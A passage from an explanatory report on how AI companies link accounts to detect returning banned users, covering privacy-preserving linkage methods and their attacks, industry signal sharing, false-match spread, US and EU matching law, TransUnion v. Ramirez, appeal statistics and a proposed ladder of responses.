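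The estimate is slightly off because different letter pairs sometimes hash to the same position. This happens more often with shorter filters, which hide the letters better but make unrelated names look more alike. The company can also hide the letters by flipping some bits at random. The table gives approximate average similarities for names with six letter pairs, using ten hash functions.

| Encoding | Identical names | "smith" and "smyth" | Names with no pairs in common |
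|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 positions | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 100 positions | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 positions, 5% of bits flipped | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

With 1,000 positions, the encoding loses almost nothing. Christen and colleagues report that Bloom filters and similar methods can link large databases about as accurately as readable text. The stronger protections in the last two rows bring the scores closer together, so the linker makes more errors. Encoding also rules out ordinary clerical review, because a reviewer who sees only ones and zeros can't tell that one name is a nickname for the other.

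### Attacks and hardened versions

Bloom filters keep the patterns that make linkage possible, and an attacker can use them to recover names. If Smith is the most common surname in a country, the most common filter in an encoded customer file probably stands for Smith. The attacker then knows which positions the letter pairs of "smith" set, and can use these to work out other names that contain "sm" or "th".

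Another attack uses the similarities between records and doesn't require the hash functions or the key. The attacker builds one network linking encoded names that resemble each other and another from a public list of names, then looks for the best match between the two networks. A name that closely resembles 30 others in one network probably does so in the other.

Christen and colleagues note that such attacks have correctly identified some encoded values even in large real databases. The attacker needs readable data similar to the encoded file, which for names could be a voter register. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) adds that Bloom filters have no formal privacy guarantee and are weakest when a field has few possible values.

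Hardened versions are designed to break up the patterns. One method adds the year of birth to each letter pair before hashing, so Smiths born in different years get different filters and no single pattern stands out. But if one record has the wrong year, identical surnames look unrelated. Flipping bits at random blurs the patterns without depending on another field, but it reduces accuracy, as the table shows. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* describes one such method, RAPPOR, as largely unvalidated in practice.

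Even a hardened filter gives little protection if a participant leaks its settings. Christen and colleagues call collusion between a data owner and the linkage unit one of the biggest weaknesses of current methods, because an owner who reveals the key and settings can let the unit decode everyone else's records. The risk grows with the number of participants. If each of 31 companies independently had a 1% chance of leaking the key and settings in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 27%.

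### Private set intersection and secure computation

Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without a linkage unit or a shared key. Suppose company A has a list of banned passport numbers and company B wants to know whether any of its customers are on it. Each company converts every passport number into a number *x* by an agreed method and picks a secret exponent, *a* for A and *b* for B. Raising *x* to a secret exponent and keeping only the remainder after division by an agreed prime hides *x* from anyone who doesn't know the exponent.

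B locks its customers' numbers with *b* and sends them to A, which locks them again with *a* and returns them in the same order. A also sends its own list locked with *a*, and B adds the second lock. The order of the locks makes no difference, because

(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ.

If a passport is on both lists, B therefore sees the same double-locked number twice. In a toy example with x = 4, a = 3, b = 5 and the prime 23, A's lock gives 18, and B's lock then turns 18 into 3. In the other order, B's lock gives 12, and A's lock then turns 12 into 3. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to work out the secret exponents.

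B learns which of its customers are on A's list and how long the list is, but not who else is on it. A learns how many customers B checked. B can't guess the rest of the list by itself because it doesn't have *a*. It could cheat by adding other people's passport numbers to its own list, but a limit on how many numbers it may submit would make that harder.

The method needs exact agreement, so it suits passport, card and phone numbers but would not match "smith" with "smyth". It could compare names and birthdays that agree exactly, but hiding the data would not make those matches any more reliable than they were in the voter data.

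Secure multi-party computation can handle records that nearly agree. Each company splits its data into pieces that look random on their own, and the companies calculate with those pieces. They could calculate a full match weight for each pair of records and reveal only whether it passed the threshold. Christen and colleagues say this gives provable privacy but generally requires a lot of computing and communication, which is why most real projects use methods such as Bloom filters.

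Private set intersection can take far less computing time than secure computation, which has to compare pairs. If a processor can apply 10,000 locks a second, private set intersection on 500 million customers takes about 28 hours of processor time, which the companies can divide among many machines. If secure computation compares 1,000 pairs a second, it would take 158 years to compare the five trillion pairs in the invented case, and 58 days to compare the five billion left after blocking. The ordinary program that scores 250,000 pairs a second would finish those five billion in under six hours.

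### Sharing lists of banned actors

Technology companies already share information about people who sexually exploit children. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, runs a programme called Lantern in which members post "signals", such as a web address, the hash of an abusive image or details of an account. According to the coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies had joined by the end of 2025 and members shared 983,602 signals that year. In 2025 the signals contributed to action against at least 31,504 accounts beyond those that the companies sharing the signals had already dealt with.

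Lantern protects people mainly through rules and access controls. A company must review a case by hand before posting a signal. A company that receives a signal must investigate and may act only if it finds a breach of its own policies. Lantern does not allow automatic enforcement. When the suspect is a child, members take extra care to confirm that sharing is necessary and send the signal only to the company concerned, which exposes far fewer details than posting it to all members.

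AI companies that shared lists of banned users would find the second review harder than Lantern's members do. Most Lantern signals concern content, and only 6,941 of the 2025 signals (0.7%) were account information. A company that receives the address of an abusive image can look at the image. If Anthropic told OpenAI that a customer had used Claude to plan a cyberattack, the evidence would be in Anthropic's logs. OpenAI could check whether the person had done something similar with ChatGPT, but it couldn't check whether Anthropic had the right person unless Anthropic also handed over conversations, which would reduce privacy further.

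Small companies may depend most on the sender's judgement. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, says members should act on signals only after sufficient checks, which take dedicated resources. It also warns that publicity about the programme could lead governments to press members for user data.

The Tech Coalition does not publish an error rate, and the number of accounts acted on is no substitute for one. That number fell from 102,082 in the *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* to 31,504 a year later. The coalition attributes such changes partly to how members process signals and track the results, which they report voluntarily.

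### How one false match spreads

Suppose company A wrongly links an innocent customer to a banned fraudster and shares the customer's phone number. Company B finds the number on one of its own accounts and correctly concludes that the account belongs to the same customer. Because this match is correct, B can't detect A's mistake from its own data. Under Lantern's rules, B would look for rule-breaking on its own service, find none and leave the account open. If B instead bans everyone on A's list, the customer loses both accounts.

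At the ban threshold in the earlier invented case, company A makes 855 true links and five false ones. If it shares them all, and each person has accounts with three other companies that ban automatically, the five false links lead to 20 wrongful bans across the four companies. At the original setting, with 5,000 false links, there would be 20,000. Only a few companies offer the strongest AI models, so one false link could cut a customer off from nearly all of them.

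Sharing reports can also make a weak accusation look strong. Suppose the odds that a customer is a banned fraudster are 1 to 100 before any reports, and each independent report multiplies those odds by 20. Company A's report raises the odds to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. If company B bans the customer because of A's report and then posts its own, company C sees two reports. If C treats them as independent, it calculates odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The probability should still be 17%, because B added no evidence.

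In one Lantern case, by contrast, signals from Meta matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had removed before they saw the signals. The match therefore gave both companies good reason to be more confident in their decisions.

A wrong link can also spread when A shares data about a group of accounts. If A has mistakenly merged one actor's 50 accounts with another's 200, it may share all their cards and phone numbers with B as belonging to one actor. B may then merge the two actors' accounts on its own service.

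Corrections don't spread between companies as easily as the original signals do. In Lantern, only the company that posted a signal can remove it. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information, but this is not a count of mistakes because some had reached the end of their retention period. After a removal, the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal. This protects the person's privacy, but the coalition can't later tell other members whose ban to reconsider. Unless the company that posted the signal tells them directly, they may keep the customer banned after that company has admitted its mistake.

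## What should happen between a link and a penalty

In the example of one false match spreading between two companies, company B could not find company A's mistake in its own data. Nobody asked the customer, who might have cleared it up at once by explaining that the fraudster was a former flatmate who had used the same laptop.

The cost-based threshold described earlier treats everyone with the same score alike. At the ban threshold, where the odds of a match are 20 to 1, about one in 21 of the people who only just reach it is innocent. The score can't distinguish the innocent people from the rest, so the company needs new evidence.

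A denial adds almost none, because nearly everyone denies the link. If 95% of returning users and 99% of innocent customers do so, a denial lowers the odds only from 20 to about 19. But the company could ask the customer to join a video call with the person who held the banned account. Suppose 60% of innocent customers can arrange this, and 2% of returning users can find someone to play the part. For a customer who manages it, the odds fall to

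20 × 0.02 / 0.60 = 0.67,

a 40% chance of a match, which is far too low for a ban. For a customer who doesn't, the odds rise to 49, or 98%. Some of those customers will still be innocent, perhaps because they no longer speak to the flatmate.

### Rules that already apply to matched data

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 added rules on record matching to the Privacy Act. Under these rules, a US government agency may not cut someone's benefits or take other adverse action because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and how to contest it, and given them time to reply. If no other rule sets a period, they get 30 days.

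Verification means investigating the fact that would justify the penalty. If a match suggests that a claimant has undeclared savings, the agency must confirm the amount, when the claimant had it, and whether they really had access to it for their own use. Finding the claimant's name on a relative's bank account would not be enough. By the same standard, an AI company would have to confirm that a customer had used the banned account, not just that the customer's account and the banned one shared a device.

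The Act has two main exceptions. An agency's Data Integrity Board, a group of senior officials, can waive verification for simple information about benefits if it is highly confident that the information is accurate. An agency can also act without waiting if the delay might threaten public health or safety.

Before any matching starts, the agencies must also sign an agreement that lists every data field they will use and any assessments of the records' accuracy. The agreement lasts at most 18 months, with a possible extension of one year, and anyone can ask for a copy. An agency that supplies records must stop if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping verification. That duty would suit AI companies that share lists of banned users, but the Act does not cover them.

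Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes it as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. When a decision relies on either of those exceptions, the person affected can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. It seems unsettled whether losing an AI account is a significant enough effect, though that would be easier to argue for a programmer who loses months of work than for someone who only asked for recipes.

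The European Commission wants to loosen the article. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited outside limited exceptions. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing article applies until they finish.

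The closest US rule for private companies is in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus and other firms that sell reports on consumers to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" (quoted in Hudson Cook's *Regulatory Reversal*). The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, said in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) that matching people by name alone breached this duty. It withdrew that opinion in May 2025, but the duty remains because it is in the statute. The duty probably doesn't cover an AI company that bans its own customers, because the company isn't selling reports on them.

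### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The best-known case under that Act concerns a very poor linkage rule. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold an extra service that told businesses when a customer was a "potential match" to someone on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom US companies may not deal. Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* explains that the service compared only first and last names, which produced many false matches.

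In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The staff refused because his name had been matched to a "terrorist list", although it was only similar to a name on the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). His wife bought the car in her name instead. The match embarrassed Ramirez in front of his family and led him to cancel a holiday, according to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021).

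Comparing dates of birth would have prevented nearly all such errors. In Block's electoral data, dates of birth agreed by chance 0.01% of the time. At that rate, about one of 8,185 false alerts would have remained, if the Treasury list gave everyone's date of birth.

Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people with alerts on their files. The jury awarded each of them nearly $1,000 for the violations and more than $6,000 in punitive damages, according to the Federalist Society. An appeals court cut the total from about $60 million to $40 million.

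The US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) overturned that result by five votes to four. The majority held that someone can seek damages in federal court only if the violation caused them concrete harm. TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing the alert for 1,853 people, who could sue over the alert's inaccuracy. The other 6,332 could not, because no business had received their reports in the period the case covered. Ramirez had also complained about the format of the letters telling people about the alerts, but the Court found that only he had shown harm from it. The reduced award came to about $4,900 per person, so paying that amount to only the 1,853 would have totalled about $9 million.

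Justice Thomas, joined by the three liberal justices, argued that the others had suffered harm too. In a separate dissent, Justice Kagan wrote that the Court had for the first time barred a specific class of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

The Court decided who could sue, and did not approve of matching by name alone. Its distinction between a stored alert and one that a business has received is partly useful for AI companies. A false link in a company's database does little damage while nobody acts on it, and sharing it with another company resembles sending the credit report. But an AI company can also harm the customer without involving a third party, by banning them.

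### What AI companies tell the people they ban

Anthropic lists repeated breaches of its usage policy, sign-up from an unsupported location and breaches of its terms of service as reasons for a ban. It warns users if it believes their prompts break the policy. Banned users can log in to fill out an appeal form, delete their account and usually export their data, though the type of violation may limit what they can export.

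OpenAI gives warnings for some violations and may temporarily suspend an account that appears hijacked. It may close an account if the user does not complete a required identity check. Users can appeal through a link in the closure email or through a form.

Neither company lists a link to a banned account as a separate reason, though evading a ban could fall under OpenAI's "circumventing security or access restrictions". Neither promises to show users the evidence or to have a different person review it on appeal.

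Some users do learn that a link was the reason. In November 2026 many ChatGPT users complained of sudden closures, and one Pro subscriber said OpenAI had cited a suspected connection to an account it had closed earlier. The user denied having another account and lost an appeal about an hour after filing it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026). OpenAI had given no general explanation, and outsiders cannot tell whether the closure was a mistake, because a returning user would probably have told the same story. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that shared payment cards and devices were common among the closed accounts, but it relies partly on readers' comments.

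Others get less information. No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, describes a paying Claude user whose notice mentioned suspicious signals and the usage policy but didn't name any conduct. After three to four weeks, Anthropic rejected the appeal in equally general terms. This is one family's account, but such a notice would give an innocent person nothing specific to rebut.

### Why reversals don't measure false matches

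*No AI Lockout* quotes 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025, which match the figures in Anthropic's own report. Anthropic's figures for January to June 2026 are much higher.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
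| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest period, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Reversals may have risen faster because a larger share of the bans were mistaken, or because reviewers became more generous or better at spotting mistakes. The published counts are consistent with any of these explanations.

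The share of bans that were wrong may differ from 10.6%, because the people who appeal are not a random sample and reviewers don't catch every mistake. The two invented companies below would publish identical figures.

| Invented figures | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful bans | 500 | 20,000 |
| Appeals by wrongly banned users | 400 | 2,000 |
| Appeals by rightly banned users | 3,600 | 2,000 |
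| Reversals, all of wrongful bans | 400 | 400 |
| Reversals per appeal | 10% | 10% |
| Share of bans that were wrong | 0.5% | 20% |

At company X, most wrongly banned users appeal, and all who do win. At company Y, nine in ten wrongly banned users don't appeal, and reviewers recognise only a fifth of the mistakes in the appeals they review.

Even a reliable rate of wrongful bans would not give the false match rate, because many bans involve no link. For example, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that look for forbidden content, and these can misclassify a conversation. A company may also decide that a ban based on a correct link was too harsh and reverse it.

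To measure its false matches, a company would have to record which bans depended on a link. Reviewers with more evidence than the program had would then check a random sample of those bans, including ones that nobody appealed. The company could use the methods for sampling clerical review described earlier to decide how many to check.

### The mistaken suspensions of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended an unknown number of accounts by mistake. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the company's status updates. About two hours after it started investigating, OpenAI wrote that "an issue" had caused the suspensions. It soon said that its services had recovered, but five hours later it was still finding more affected users. The next morning, it reported that it had restored their access.

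OpenAI didn't say in its updates what the issue was, and nothing in its statements suggests that linkage caused it. A faulty linkage rule could suspend many people at once, for example by treating a blank device field as a shared device, but so could a faulty classifier. The incident therefore isn't evidence about OpenAI's false match rate.

There seems to have been no second mass suspension in July. An OpenAI employee gave the date of the mass suspension as July 5 in a reply to *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a complaint on the company's forum. But the exchange was already online by June 16, so the employee almost certainly meant June 5. *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate fault on June 25 that cancelled some users' subscriptions without suspending their accounts.

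Madbaron's complaint also shows a weakness in the appeals process. Madbaron had appealed immediately and lost, and believed that users who waited had got their accounts back automatically. OpenAI's employee replied that the company had closed this account a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand, so it may have been a different case. But the employee confirmed that support staff cannot reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. Support had earlier acknowledged that this was frustrating for people whose appeals came before "a broader fix was in place".

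A company may discover, months after linking accounts, that thousands of customers share an internet address it relied on. This weakens every link based on that address. The company should then recalculate the scores for those links and reopen any bans whose scores no longer meet the threshold, even if the users never appealed or lost their appeal.

### A ladder of responses

A company has options between doing nothing and imposing a ban. The table below proposes a set of responses, using probabilities from the invented case where available. The more harm a mistake would do, the more the company should establish before acting.

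| Response | What the company should establish | Review | What the customer should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check | At least a one-in-three chance of a link | None, if failing brings no automatic penalty | A reason for the check, and another way to pass for people without documents |
| Temporary limit on risky features | A link is more likely than not, and waiting could cause harm | One person, within days | Immediate notice and an end date |
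| Ban | At least a 95% chance of a link, some evidence beyond the original score, and a sound first ban | A trained reviewer, and a different one on appeal | The finding, time to reply, and a copy of their data |
| Warning to other companies | Everything needed for a ban, and evidence that each shared detail belongs to the banned person | Two people, then the receiving company's own investigation | Notice, and a correction to every recipient if the link proves false |
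| Police referral | A serious threat, with the evidence for conduct, links and identity kept separate | A senior reviewer and a lawyer | Notice when it no longer endangers anyone |

The lower steps can make the ban more accurate. In the invented case, 1,505 accounts pass the warning threshold, of which 1,279 belong to returning users and 226 to innocent customers. Suppose the company gives all of them an extra check that 90% of innocent customers and 20% of returning users pass. The 90% figure is similar to the best result in the home tests of identity checks. About 1,023 returning users and 23 innocent customers would then fail.

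Banning everyone who fails would catch more returning users than the 855 above the ban threshold, but it would wrongly ban 23 people instead of five. With a wrongful ban counted as 20 times as bad as a missed one, the result is worse overall. If a reviewer hears from the people who failed, and clears three-quarters of the innocent ones and 5% of the returning users, the company bans about 972 returning users and six innocent customers. That is 117 more returning users than the threshold alone catches, and about one more wrongful ban.

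These results depend on a check that separates the two groups well. A passport check does this only if the company knows who held the banned account. Otherwise, a returning user can pass by showing a genuine passport.

A ban for returning depends on the first ban being correct. If 3% of first bans were mistakes, and the people banned by mistake came back at the same rate as other banned people, then about 3% of those banned for returning would have done nothing wrong, even with perfect linkage. A reviewer should therefore look at the original conduct as well as the link.

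A company needs more than evidence of common control before it warns other companies. It may be right that one person ran two accounts and still share a phone number that belongs to that person's mother. It should also keep a list of the companies that received each warning, so that it can correct mistakes that Lantern's members may otherwise never hear about.

Many police referrals don't require a link. If someone threatens a school from one account, the company can report that account's messages without claiming that the writer has another. Most of Anthropic's reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material didn't need a link either. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 of its 15,079 reports (84%) came from uploads that matched known images. A link can still help the police judge a threat, as it might have in the Tumbler Ridge case. If lives are at risk, the company should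 pass on even a doubtful link and state how doubtful it is, instead of waiting for 99.9%. The Privacy Act has a similar exception for public safety.

### Should the company explain the link?

The argument against explaining a ban is that it teaches offenders how the company caught them. Someone who learns that they were caught through a device fingerprint will change the device next time and keep everything else. The company then loses one of its best signals for that person and for everyone they tell. The damage is greatest for signals that offenders can easily change, such as the timing patterns Khilar found in programs that run many accounts.

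Keeping a signal secret protects it only partly, because an offender can open several accounts, change one detail on each and learn from which ones are banned. This takes time and money, and a casual offender may not bother, so secrecy probably works best against the people who do the least harm.

The government's practice partly answers the worry that disclosing matching signals helps people evade them. US agencies disclose every field they match on, yet matching still works because a benefit claimant can't easily get a new Social Security number. But an AI user can easily get a new payment card, so the comparison only supports disclosing signals that are hard to change. For instance, telling users that the company compares their requests to the AI may not help an offender avoid being linked if they still need assistance with the same project.

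A company can also disclose the finding without revealing the signal behind it. If it writes, "We believe you also controlled an account that we closed in March", an innocent customer knows which accusation to answer, and an offender learns little. But the innocent customer may not think to mention sharing a flatmate's laptop. The company could ask everyone who appeals the same questions, such as whether they share devices, cards or an internet connection, so that the questions don't reveal which signal it used. A reviewer from outside the linkage team could then see all the evidence and test it against the answers. If an investigation is under way, the company could delay the notice for a fixed time instead of withholding it.

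Whether a company should give a fuller explanation depends on how many mistakes it would correct and how many offenders it would help. Suppose an explanation lets four of the five innocent customers above the ban threshold clear themselves. At the same 20-to-1 ratio of harm, that benefit equals the harm of missing 80 returning users, so the company should explain unless doing so would let more than about 9% of the 855 returning users escape. With 50 false links instead of five, and the same success rate on appeal, it could accept 800 escapes. The case for secrecy therefore depends on the links being accurate, which a company can't show without knowing its false match rate.
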